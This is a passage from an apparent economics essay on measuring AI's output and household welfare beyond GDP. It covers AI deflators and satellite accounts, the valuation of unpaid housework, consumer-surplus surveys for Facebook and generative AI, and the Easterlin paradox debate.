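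Suppose the grocer pays $1 for an AI-written sales forecast one year. The next year, forecasts cost about 6 cents each, and the grocer buys 39 for about $2.45. At the old price, they would be worth $39. But the grocer bought only one forecast when it cost $1, and most of the extra 38 may be worth little more than the 6 cents each one cost. So even a deflator that accurately measures the fall in price can be a poor guide to how much better off the grocer is.

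The deflator may also exaggerate the fall in prices. It follows the cheapest model in each tier, so it overstates the saving for customers who stay with a more expensive one. It also sorts models by benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the connection between these scores and economic value is uncertain. They add that people use overpowered models for simple tasks, and AI tools for tasks with only marginal benefits.

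If all the quality gains had passed into final output, real American GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound and don't claim that statisticians are currently missing enough to change the headline figures materially.

They argue that so much growth barely shows up in GDP because falling prices cancel it out. The island resembles a country that exports far more each year but gets much less for each unit, a pattern the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth" in 1958. Semiconductors were similar for decades, with their performance improving enormously while their share of GDP stayed fairly stable.

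They think AI could differ from chips because it may replace workers, whereas better chips mostly made workers more productive. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with a person's wage instead of with the price of last year's AI. The price could stop falling, and the growth would start to show up in GDP. This is a forecast that their figures for 2023 to 2025 don't test.

*Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a self-published review of their work, suggests reading the growth rates as signals of what AI could produce, not as growth in GDP or welfare. It also proposes that an AI satellite account include ranges showing how much the results depend on uncertain assumptions. Both suggestions seem right.

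### Changing the assumptions

The equal split between training and serving users is the assumption with the least evidence. The table shows the effect of changing only this split.

| Share of computing used for training | AI GDP in 2025 | Training as a share of AI GDP | Real growth of AI production in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $268 billion | 25% | 2,900% |
| 50% | $251 billion | 44% | 2,300% |
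| 70% | $233 billion | 66% | 1,700% |

The total barely changes, and growth stays extraordinary with these deflators. But training's share of the island's output goes from a quarter to two-thirds, and that share matters most for judging whether AI is producing for people or for itself. The 44 percent in the middle row just restates the assumed 50 percent.

The markup is uncertain too, since outsiders know little about AI companies' margins. A markup of 1.2 instead of 1.5 would reduce AI GDP to $218 billion.

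AI GDP is also a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract the value that chips and models lose as they age. If half of the $450 billion that American firms spent on computers in 2024 and 2025 was for AI, and the equipment lasts four years, these purchases alone lost about $56 billion of value in 2025. If models last two years, the training done in 2024 and 2025 lost about $77 billion. Subtracting both leaves a net product of about $117 billion, less than half of the published total. These lifetimes are guesses, but the assets are so short-lived that the loss would be a large part of the total under any reasonable guess.

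### What AI uses itself

An account of output that AI consumes would sort the same flows by user. One part would cover what AI developers use themselves, such as training, AI tools for their own research, and the power, chips and buildings they buy from the rest of the economy. The other would cover the services they supply to households, governments and other businesses.

Here is a made-up example for the island's own output:

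| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Services to households | 60 | 65 |
| Services to governments and other businesses | 80 | 85 |
| Training and services used by AI developers | 110 | 350 |
| Total | 250 | 500 |
| Share used by AI developers | 44% | 70% |

If AI output doubled but everyone outside the AI industry got only 7 percent more, Korinek and McKelvey's total would show the doubling, and readers would have to work out the 7 percent from its components. With actual data on users, statisticians could also trace the services businesses buy through to household consumption.

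As with other investment, one year's figures would prove little. It would be more worrying if developers' own use kept growing for several years while services to everyone else did not.

No statistical agency appears to have proposed an account of AI's own consumption. BEA plans to measure how much AI production contributes to the economy, but its stated scope doesn't include who uses the output. The island comes closest to such an account because it already separates training from exports. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge agencies to start work on AI satellite accounts now. In the longer paper, they point out that national accounts began counting research as an asset only decades after this was proposed. They also ask for systematic data on how companies divide their computing, which an account of AI's consumption would need first.

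### Accounts that include households

Other proposals start from the benefits and costs of AI for the people who use it. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of AI use, which statisticians could produce fairly soon, and reforms to the accounts that would take longer.

For the index, AI providers would report how many tokens their models process, broken down by the customer's industry and region. Surveys can't replace these reports. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18 percent of American firms had used AI in the two weeks before they answered in December 2025, but it wasn't designed to measure how intensively they used it. Listing AI developers as a separate group of customers would also supply part of the missing account of AI's own consumption. The index would still measure only volume, so an AI agent that works all night and fails would count for much more than a short answer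 that solves someone's problem.

The longer-term reforms would give AI chips, data centres and AI services their own lines in the accounts, and add AI to a satellite account for household production, which covers unpaid work such as cooking and childcare. The American Time Use Survey could include questions about how much time AI saves people. But existing household accounts value unpaid work by the hours people spend on it. If a parent does ten hours of housework a week, valued at $15 an hour, the account records $150. If a machine takes over two of those hours, the account records $120, although the same work gets done and the parent has more free time. Brookings suggests treating AI devices in the home as household capital and measuring the services they provide.

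Brookings also wants an AI satellite account to subtract costs that GDP leaves out, including data breaches, loss of privacy and the erosion of creators' intellectual property. Statisticians would have to put a price on privacy and decide which harms to blame on AI. Kuznets's critics similarly said that statisticians would have to make bold judgements about "regrettable necessities". These judgements are less risky in a satellite account, because GDP stays the same and people who disagree with the deductions can ignore them.

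Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would change the goal of measurement. Ruan, a researcher in Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, defines value as what something adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. Health, relationships, control over one's own life, the state of the planet and the distribution of gains would all count. A large gain in one area could not make up for falling below a critical threshold in another. GDP, prices and profits would remain as partial signals. On this view, an AI company could earn a great deal while creating little value or even destroying it. Ruan extends the idea to national accounting but deliberately gives no equations and leaves measurement to later work, so statisticians could not yet compile such an account.

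## Unpaid work, free services and time

GDP can also understate welfare because it misses benefits that nobody pays for. When a parent cooks dinner or a free chatbot helps a child with algebra, people benefit but GDP stays the same. Economists have estimated the value of some of these benefits. The totals are large, but they depend heavily on how researchers price the benefits.

### Putting a price on housework

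Statisticians first need to know how people spend their time. For the American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003, interviewers phone people and ask them to list everything they did the previous day, in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. They collect about 9,000 of these one-day diaries a year. Researchers normally count only the main activity, so an hour of cooking while a toddler plays nearby counts as cooking and not as childcare.

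Statisticians count an activity as work if the household could pay someone else to do it, a test that the economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934. Cooking passes this test, but eating and sleeping don't.

To price hours of unpaid work, statisticians can use the wage of a hired worker, such as a cleaner or nanny, or the person's own wage, which is what they would have earned in an hour of paid work. If a lawyer and a shop assistant each do ten hours of housework a week and a cleaner costs $15 an hour, each person's housework is worth $150 a week under the first method, but the lawyer's is worth more under the second because the lawyer earns more.

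| | Own wage per hour | Value at the cleaner's wage | Value at own wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $60 | $150 | $600 |
| Shop assistant | $14 | $150 | $140 |

If housework is valued at the wage of the person doing it, the lawyer's is worth over four times as much as the shop assistant's, even if both homes are equally clean. If the lawyer gets a raise, the lawyer's housework is worth still more. A person's own wage measures the earnings they gave up to do the work, while a cleaner's wage is closer to the value of the result. The own-wage method also requires guessing a wage for people who have no job.

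BEA values unpaid household work at the wage of household workers. Americans did 308 billion hours of this work in 2020 (Bridgman, Craig and Kanal, 2022, *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*). At $12.71 an hour, that comes to $3.9 trillion. Most employees earn a higher wage, so using their own wages would raise the total, for example to $6.2 trillion at $20 an hour. BEA also counts $1.4 trillion for the services of cars, appliances and other durable goods.

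### The American and British accounts

| | Household production as a percentage of GDP |
|---|---|
| United States, 1965 | 37 |
| United States, 2020 | 25 |
| United Kingdom, 2014 | 62 |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | 61 |

The British figures come from ONS, the UK's statistical office, which valued unpaid household services at £1.7 trillion in 2023.

BEA has since narrowed its definition of household production. *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) leaves out leisure goods, such as boats, and the use of cars for commuting. Under this definition, household production in 2024 was 16 percent of an extended GDP that includes it, or about 19 percent of the rest of the economy.

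Household production's share of consumption was much higher, at 30 percent. Households produce only things to consume, whereas GDP also includes investment and government services. Bridgman also counts ingredients in this measure of consumption, to make a home-cooked meal comparable with a restaurant meal. If a dinner takes $12 of food, $1 of wear on the cooker and an hour of work valued at $15, its value added is $16, but it counts as $28 of consumption.

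Much of the threefold gap between the British and American estimates of the value of housework seems to come from the methods rather than from how much housework families do. BEA mostly prices the hours people work, while ONS often prices what they produce and then subtracts inputs such as petrol. For example, ONS values laundry using the number of loads and the price of a wash, and childcare using the hourly price childminders charge per child. If a parent cooks for an hour while minding two children, BEA counts one hour of cooking, while ONS counts the meal and two hours of childcare.

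American parents of children under 13 spent about five hours a day in 2019 looking after them while doing something else. Bridgman and colleagues leave this time out of their estimates, partly because employers usually pay people less for being on call than for doing the work, and nobody knows how much less this time should count. Economists at Bard College did include supervision in estimates that the Labor Department planned to evaluate, according to Axios' *"Women's work" could soon be officially measured in government data* (2024).

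Although unpaid work is large, including it in GDP slightly lowers measured growth. Between 1965 and 2020, American GDP grew by 6.3 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, and by 6.1 percent with household production included. In the UK, GDP grew by 47 percent between 2014 and 2023, and by 46 percent with unpaid services included.

The American gap reflects women's move into paid work. Suppose a parent who looks after a child at home takes a job that adds $40,000 to GDP and sends the child to a nursery for $15,000. GDP rises by $55,000. If the parent's childcare was also worth $15,000, the family has only $40,000 more of goods and services. So leaving unpaid work out of GDP has exaggerated the gains from growth over this period.

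Bridgman and colleagues found that household production softened the fall in output in 2020, during the pandemic, even after adjusting for inflation. But hours of household work rose by less than 3 percent that year, while the wage used to value them rose by 16 percent, from $10.93 to $12.71. Most of the apparent softening therefore came from the higher wage. Bridgman and colleagues think people stuck at home may have valued a clean house more, but they acknowledge that the pandemic made the estimates less certain.

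### How people feel during the day

In *National Time Accounting* (2009), Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues proposed adding emotions to time-use diaries, which ordinarily don't show whether people enjoyed what they were doing. Participants describe a day's activities and rate how strongly they felt various emotions during each one. The main measure is the U-index, the percentage of time people spend in an unpleasant state. A period counts as unpleasant if the person's most intense emotion was negative.

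Suppose someone is awake for 16 hours. During an hour of commuting, they rate their stress at 4 and their happiness at 2. During an hour of filling in forms, they rate their frustration at 5 and their happiness at 1. Their strongest emotion is positive the rest of the time, so their U-index is 2/16, or 12.5 percent. If software fills in the forms and they read a novel instead, the index drops to about 6 percent, with no change in GDP.

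The U-index doesn't require people to use the rating scale in the same way. Someone who rates every emotion two points higher gets the same result, because only the order of the ratings matters. The disadvantage is that an hour of grief counts the same as an hour of mild irritation.

Researchers used this approach to compare women in Rennes, France, with women in Columbus, Ohio. The French women spent less of their time in an unpleasant state, although the American women reported being more satisfied with their lives.

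### Paying people to give up Facebook

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending GDP to include the benefits (the "B") of new and free goods. It values a free service by finding out how much money people would accept to go without it.

The researchers recruited 2,885 American Facebook users in 2016 and 2017. Each participant chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment picked at random from 12 amounts between $1 and $1,000. The researchers carried out one in every 200 choices, so a choice could have real consequences. They checked online for 30 days that the people they paid had stayed off Facebook.

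Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated, from the share of users who accepted each amount, that half would give up Facebook for $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. They used this estimate in two calculations of economic growth between 2003, before Facebook existed, and 2017.

The simpler calculation adds $506 to 2017 GDP for each of 202 million American users, and nothing to 2003 GDP. This $102 billion raises total real growth over the period from 28.8 to 29.5 percent, or by 0.05 percentage points a year.

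The other calculation treats Facebook's arrival as a fall in price. In 2003 nobody could use it, just as nobody would if it were too expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the price at which demand disappears at $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or about $2,790 in 2017 dollars. The benefit per user is the fall from $2,790 to $506, multiplied by the average of the quantities used before and after (zero and one):

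½ × ($2,790 − $506) ≈ $1,140

For all users this comes to $231 billion, which adds 0.11 points a year to growth as a simple average, or 0.08 with compounding.

This result depends heavily on the top price, which no market reveals:

| Price at which nobody would use Facebook, 2003 dollars | Annual growth including Facebook, 2003–2017 |
|---|---|
| Facebook left out | 1.83% |
| $780 | 1.84% |
| $2,152 | 1.91% |
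| $8,126 | 2.20% |

The lowest price comes from a rule of thumb that an economist developed for a new breakfast cereal. The highest comes from including the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers. The preferred estimate leaves these out because a few careless replies to them can change it a lot.

If Facebook were valued like housework, by the hours spent on it, its value would be nearly ten times what the typical user would accept to give it up. Users spent about 240 hours a year on it, which comes to $4,800 per person at $20 an hour.

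GDP can fall while people become better off if a free feature replaces something they used to buy. Suppose people buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone one year, and the next year they buy a $300 phone with an equally good camera in it. They have everything they had before and an extra $200, but their spending on these goods, and its contribution to GDP, has fallen by $200. Statisticians can correct for this by adjusting the phone's price for its better quality, but few countries do so systematically for smartphones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that better smartphone cameras added about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth. That is a very large effect for one feature, and the estimate relies on a study in a Dutch university laboratory.

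### What generative AI is worth to its users

Some of the same researchers have applied the method to AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,491 American AI users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, recruited online to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The main question was whether respondents would give up AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini for a month, starting the next day, for a sum between $1 and $500.

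| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users, millions | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the average monthly value per user times the number of users times 12. It measures consumer surplus, the benefit people get from something beyond what they pay for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer total of $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

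Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier published a figure of $97 billion for 2024. Collis's slides show that this is 82.3 million users times $98 a month for 12 months. But $98 is the average from the July 2025 survey. A smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of 52 cents, so the 2024 figure is probably too high.

A few enthusiastic users have a large effect on the totals. In March 2026, 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 to the average of $124.50, or nearly half of the total. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

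The average is the right figure for adding up benefits across people, but extreme answers affect it more than they affect the median. The researchers used the median for Facebook for that reason. When both are calculated from medians, Facebook's value of $102 billion in 2017 was more than six times that of generative AI in March 2026.

The survey answers about AI were also hypothetical. Nobody lost access or received any money, so people could turn down $100 without giving up real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias probably affects each survey similarly, which makes the estimated growth in value more reliable than the estimated level. That seems right, although people's attitudes to AI may also have changed between the surveys.

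Even with real money at stake, answers can be misleading if people are hooked on a service. A smoker might demand a large payment to go without cigarettes for a month and still wish they had never started. The AI paper lists "digital addiction" among the effects it leaves out. Social networks pose another problem, because each person in the Facebook experiment gave it up while their friends stayed. Some might need $42 to leave on their own but much less if everyone left together. Multiplying $42 by the number of users may therefore exaggerate what society would lose without Facebook.

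These totals are hard to compare with GDP because GDP leaves out consumer surplus. If someone buys a $3 loaf of bread and would have paid $10, GDP includes the $3 but not the other $7. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), an economics blog post, puts the $97 billion surplus from AI at about 0.33 percent of American GDP, but adding the surplus from AI and not from bread would make AI look far more important than it is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present GDP-B as a companion to GDP, and their simpler calculation for Facebook treats the value of a month's access as a price. That value can then be added to GDP, but the total still values free services by what people would demand to give them up and bread by its price in a shop.

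GDP may also already include some of AI's value. Nearly half of the respondents in March 2026 used AI for their jobs. If someone wants $200 to give up AI because it helps them earn more, part of that $200 may already be in their pay.

The estimates also leave out the cost of providing the service. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson comparing the $97 billion with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main AI companies. The comparison suggests that users got most of the benefit, but some of that benefit comes at investors' expense if companies lose money serving people who don't pay.

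Despite these doubts, the surveys are evidence that many people get something they value from AI at little or no charge. This is a reason not to judge AI's benefits to households by how much they spend on it. The surveys are much weaker evidence of how large those benefits are.

### Output that falls while people gain

Free AI services can also replace goods and services that GDP counts. Coyle and Poquiz warn that measured output could fall even as welfare rises, for example if chatbots give patients accurate advice and save them a visit to the doctor. They call this "output-saving technical change", a term they take from Hulten and Nakamura.

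Suppose a couple who would have paid a lawyer $150 for a will gets an equally good one from a free chatbot. If they save the $150, GDP is $150 lower than if they had paid the lawyer, although they have both the will and the money. If they spend it at a restaurant, GDP is the same, but they have a meal as well as the will. Either way, they are $150 better off, and GDP doesn't include the gain.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output*, an article in a newsletter about the AI industry, calls such uncounted benefits "dark output". In its example, a firm stops paying an outside provider $10,000 for a personnel service and does the same work itself with $10 of AI. The article claims that GDP falls by $9,990, which is wrong if the service was an ordinary business expense. The provider's value added falls, but the firm's rises by the same amount because its costs are lower. GDP falls only if the firm then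 charges its customers less. The argument works better for households, whose purchases are final.

Statisticians could in principle correct inflation-adjusted GDP by recording the fall in the price of a will, but legal services have no natural unit to count. SemiAnalysis points out that if AI takes over the simplest documents, the average price of the work that lawyers still do may rise. Statisticians could then record higher inflation and lower output even though clients are getting more legal services for less money.

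Coyle and Poquiz expect that total output may eventually rise as the rest of the economy adjusts. Until then, a fall in output would not show whether people were better or worse off. The couple gains, but the lawyer loses $150, and if AI did this to many occupations at once, many people could lose more in pay than they saved on wills. To tell whether most people were better off, statisticians would have to look at incomes along with free services.

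### Time saved at home

AI could also benefit people by giving them more free time. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with the washing machine, which the economist Ha-Joon Chang thinks changed the world more than the internet did. They mention robot vacuum cleaners that pick up small objects and humanoid robots on trial in people's homes. The Dangerous Economist's blog post *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) quotes smaller examples from Collis and Brynjolfsson, such as help with birthday party invitations.

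There seem to be no good measurements of how much time AI saves at home. In the 2026 survey, 83 percent used AI to look for information, 55 percent for practical guidance and 54 percent for help with writing, but the researchers didn't ask how long these tasks would have taken without it. BEA's account shows no sudden change up to 2024. Each type of housework has kept a fairly stable share of the total since 2003, though nutrition, mainly cooking, has gained a little. These figures are too early and too broad to rule out savings on particular tasks.

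Even if diaries showed less housework, statisticians would need to find out why. A parent might spend an hour less cooking because a machine did it, because the family ate worse, or because the parent had to work late. The questions about AI that Brookings wants to add to the American survey would have to distinguish these cases.

The British method would work better under automation than accounts based on hours. If a robot did all the laundry, the hours would fall but the number of loads of washing would stay the same. Neither method would record the extra free time as a benefit. In a similar case, ONS already counts riding in a self-driving car as unpaid transport work, because someone still has to supervise the car.

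### Combining consumption, leisure, inequality and length of life

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine several parts of welfare in one number. They imagine someone who will be born in a country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, how long they will live or how much they will have to work. They then calculate how much consumption in the United States would have to change for this person to consider life there as good as in another country. For example, if cutting American consumption to 90 percent of its level would make life in the United States as good as life in France, French welfare is 90 percent of American welfare.

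In a simplified version of their model, welfare λ as a fraction of the American level is given by

log λ = log(c/c<sub>US</sub>) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ<sub>US</sub>)] − ½(σ² − σ<sub>US</sub>²) + u × (e − e<sub>US</sub>)/e<sub>US</sub>

- c is average consumption, including what the government provides.
- v(ℓ) is the value of leisure.
- σ² measures inequality in consumption. It lowers welfare because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.
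- e is life expectancy, and u is the value of a year of life in that country.

A two-person example shows the effect of inequality. If one person consumes $25 and the other $75, average consumption is $50. But under the logarithmic utility that Jones and Klenow use, someone with an equal chance of being either person would be just as happy with a guaranteed consumption of about $43.

Suppose a country's consumption is 70 percent of the American level, so the first term is −0.36, while more leisure adds 0.08 and less inequality adds 0.10. If people live 2.5 percent longer and u is 4, longer lives add 0.10. The total is −0.08, which makes λ about 93 percent. If u were 2, λ would be 88 percent, so the result depends a good deal on the value placed on a year of life.

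France resembles this example. An earlier draft of the paper, *Welfare Across Countries and Time*, puts French consumption at 66 percent of the American level and French welfare at 94 percent. Longer lives, lower inequality and more leisure each add roughly 10 percentage points. The published version puts French consumption lower, at 60 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*, which also notes that the results hold under various other assumptions.

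The same is true of western Europe more generally, where welfare is about 85 percent of the American level and income is 67 percent, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being*. In many poorer countries, shorter lives and greater inequality make welfare lower than income would suggest. Still, the correlation between GDP per person and this measure of welfare is 0.98 across countries. GDP is a good guide to whether a country's welfare is high or low, but a much worse guide to the differences between countries at similar levels.

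That correlation comes from economies where people received much of what they produced, so it may not hold in a heavily automated one. Jones and Klenow's measure, λ, would handle part of that change well. If GDP doubled because firms were building data centres, but people's consumption, leisure and life expectancy stayed the same, λ would not rise. But the measure counts all time away from work as leisure. If someone lost their job to AI and public benefits kept their consumption the same, λ would rise, even if they would rather have kept working.

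## Life satisfaction as a check on economic growth

Jones and Klenow had to assume how much people value consumption, leisure and a longer life. Researchers can avoid these assumptions by asking people in surveys how good their lives are. If output grows for decades and people report no improvement, growth may not be serving them. Economists have found this pattern in several countries, but they disagree about what it means.

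### The Easterlin paradox

The World Values Survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. The Gallup World Poll asks them to imagine a ladder on which step 0 is the worst possible life for them and step 10 the best. Both questions ask people to judge their lives as a whole, unlike the U-index, which adds up feelings during a day. Researchers in this field call the answers "happiness" for short.

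Richard Easterlin was the first economist to study such data. *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin 1974) used 30 surveys from 19 countries, taken between 1946 and 1970. In every survey, the group with the highest status was happier on average than the group with the lowest. But in the United States, the only country he could follow over time, higher income did not systematically bring greater happiness. He couldn't tell whether richer countries were happier than poorer ones, but later surveys showed that they are.

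The modern version of the paradox has two parts:

- At any one time, richer people are happier than poorer people, and richer countries are happier than poorer countries.
- Over long periods, happiness does not rise more in countries whose economies grow faster.

Happiness can rise over time without contradicting the second part. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it has risen in most countries over long periods. The paradox would still hold if happiness rose by half a point both in a country that grew by 1 percent a year and in one that grew by 5 percent. So one country where income and happiness both rose can't disprove it.

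Easterlin and O'Connor (2022), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, tested the second part by checking whether countries with faster growth in GDP per person had larger yearly changes in happiness over the same years. They estimated each country's yearly change by fitting a straight line to its survey averages. In data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, covering 54 countries over an average of 28 years, an extra percentage point of growth went with an extra 0.001 points of happiness a year. At that rate, an extra percentage point of growth would take 1,000 years to raise happiness by one point. In Gallup's data, covering 96 countries over an average of 14 years, it would take 500 years. Neither estimate was statistically different from zero.

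### Happiness and the logarithm of income

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, came to the opposite conclusion. They found that people in richer countries are happier, that the link between income and happiness is about as strong across countries as it is among people in the same country, and that happiness rises as a country's economy grows. They found no income level above which more income stops making a difference to happiness.

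Economists usually write the relation as

happiness = a + β × log(income)

where a is a constant and log is the natural logarithm. Doubling income always adds 0.69 × β points, whether it goes from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. An extra $1,000 therefore matters much less to a rich person. On a graph with dollars along the bottom, the curve flattens, which can look like a threshold even though there isn't one.

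*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) estimated β from more than 1.5 million Gallup interviews between 2009 and 2019. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| What is compared | β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| People in the same country and year | 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.49 |
| Countries | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| The same countries over time | 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.83 |
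| Low-income countries over time | 0.89 | 0.26 to 1.52 |
| High-income countries over time | 1.21 | −0.33 to 2.75 |

Growth is clearly associated with rising happiness in the world as a whole and in poor countries. The estimate for rich countries is the highest in the table, but it is too imprecise to be statistically significant. Oparina and colleagues take this lack of significance as support for Easterlin, though they acknowledge that the estimate is consistent with a large effect in either direction.

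The estimate for rich countries drops to 0.27 with unemployment, health, social support, freedom, corruption and other conditions held constant. This could mean that good institutions make people happy and also make countries rich. Or growth could pay for hospitals and pensions, in which case holding health constant removes part of growth's effect on life satisfaction. Gallup's data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

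### Which countries and how many years

O'Connor objects to tests like this one because they use yearly data over a short period. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so it will move with GDP in yearly figures even if their long-run trends are unrelated. American happiness, for example, fell to its lowest recorded level in the recession of 2007–2009. Easterlin and O'Connor make the same objection to later work by Stevenson, Wolfers and Daniel Sacks, which divided up to 30 years of European data into ten-year pieces and left out the latest available wave of the World Values Survey.

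The choice of countries matters as much as the length of the period. Easterlin and O'Connor leave out 13 formerly communist countries from their main test with the World Values Survey:

| Average change per year | GDP per person | Life satisfaction, points |
|---|---|---|
| 13 formerly communist countries left out | 5.1% | 0.092 |
| 10 transition countries kept in | 2.9% | 0.036 |
| 21 less developed countries | 4.2% | 0.024 |
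| 23 developed countries | 2.3% | 0.002 |

They exclude these 13 countries because surveys there began near the end of the economic collapse of the 1990s or after it, so the data show the recovery without the fall. Among the 13, those that grew faster didn't gain more happiness. Still, including all 13 raises the estimate from 0.001 to 0.005.

The result for Gallup's data is also fragile. Easterlin and O'Connor require at least 12 years of data from each country. If they require only 10, a significant positive relation appears, which they attribute to short-run movements dominating. But the looser rule only adds eight countries and leaves the other countries' series unchanged. The additions include Yemen and the Central African Republic, where both GDP per person and happiness fell during civil wars. People there had good reason to be less happy, so I am reluctant to dismiss these cases as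 business-cycle noise.

### An effect too small to see

Even if growth raises happiness, the effect over a decade would be tiny. If β is 0.3, ten years of 2 percent growth would raise the logarithm of income by about 0.2, and happiness by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points on a ten-point scale.

Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people per country each year. In rich countries, individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.94, so a national average has a standard error of 1.94 / √1,000, or about 0.06. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the effect of ten years of growth. Gallup would have to interview more than 16,000 people in each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect.

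Using many years and many countries helps, but other influences on happiness are much larger than the 0.06 points that ten years of growth would add. Between 2005 and 2019, Germany's average on the ladder rose by about 0.05 points a year and Greece's fell by about 0.06, so each country moved that far in about a year.

This changes how one should read the figure of 1,000 years. An extra percentage point of growth adds about 0.01 a year to the logarithm of income, so multiplying Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates by 100 turns them into values of β:

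| Data | Implied β | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 54 countries | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Gallup, 96 countries | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 |

The first range includes 0.3 and 0.45 but excludes 0.75, the value from comparing countries, though the two surveys use different questions. The long-run data therefore suggest that growth raises a country's life satisfaction less than the gap between rich and poor countries would imply, but they can't show that growth has no effect.

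Easterlin and O'Connor add that even at their largest estimate, 0.01, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take 100 years to raise happiness by one point. Yet that estimate implies a β of 1, which is stronger than the relation found by comparing rich and poor countries. The rise is slow because an extra percentage point of annual growth takes a century to make a country 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been.

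The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a small effect. In *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, Clark and Senik (2010) ask whether the correlation is "too small to matter". With a β of 0.3, doubling everyone's income raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points. For comparison, Oparina and colleagues find that unemployed people score 0.45 points lower than others with the same income, education and health.

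### Why growth might do so little

Easterlin's own explanation is that people judge their income against other people's. Suppose

happiness = 0.4 × log(own income) − 0.3 × log(average income)

A person whose income doubles gains 0.28 points of life satisfaction if no one else's income changes, but only 0.07 points if everyone's income doubles. Winning the lottery makes people happier, but if everyone won, the incomes they compare themselves with would rise too.

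Comparison with neighbours explains why rich people are happier than poor people in the same country. It doesn't explain why rich countries are happier than poor ones, unless people also compare themselves with foreigners. O'Connor accepts that the difference between countries needs another explanation and offers one from Easterlin. The countries of north-western Europe were the first to industrialise and the first to introduce unemployment insurance, worker protection and other policies that make people happier. On this account, their wealth and happiness have related historical causes, but the wealth didn't directly cause the happiness.

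People also get used to higher incomes. In surveys that follow the same people for years in Britain, Germany and Australia, changes in income affect life satisfaction only a quarter to a half as much as comparisons between different people would suggest. Adaptation can't be complete, because then rich people would be no happier than poor people unless their incomes kept rising faster.

A third explanation is that most people may receive little of the growth. In the ten-person economy used earlier for distributional accounts, national income grew by 10 percent and all of the gain went to the owner, whose income rose from $300 to $420. If β is 0.3, average happiness rises by 0.010 points, compared with 0.029 if everyone's income had grown by 10 percent. O'Connor cites research on 46 countries between 1981 and 2012, which found that growth was more likely to bring rising happiness where inequality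 was not increasing and people continued to trust one another.

Growth can also harm people in ways that lead them to spend more. If a city becomes more polluted and less friendly, residents may buy air purifiers and pay for entertainment they used to get from neighbours. Their spending raises GDP but leaves them no happier. O'Connor calls this "defensive growth", and it closely resembles Kuznets's complaint about counting the costs of city life as income.

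### What the answers measure

All these calculations treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, argued that nothing in the data justifies this, because the answers rank people without showing how far apart those people are.

Suppose a survey offers three answers, and the results change like this:

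| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 20% | 15% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 72% |
| Very happy | 20% | 13% |
| Average if the answers count as 1, 2 and 3 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Average if they count as 0, 2 and 3 | 1.80 | 1.83 |

Happiness falls on the first scale and rises on the second, which treats escaping misery as worth more than going from pretty happy to very happy. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with rescalings they considered plausible. The problem is especially relevant to growth because the spread of answers has changed much as in the table. In *The Great Happiness Moderation*, Clark, Flèche and Senik (2012) found that in most countries with growing incomes, fewer people reported very low happiness and fewer reported very high happiness. The average stayed flat, but someone who cares most about the least happy people would consider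 the change progress.

People may also change what they mean by a number. A woman might put her life on step 7 in both 1990 and 2020, but in 2020 rate her 1990 life as step 5. Her original answers show no change, but by her 2020 standards she has gained two steps. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik used such recollections to correct American data. They found that well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in line with GDP. The correction depends on memory, though, and people may remember the past as worse than it felt.

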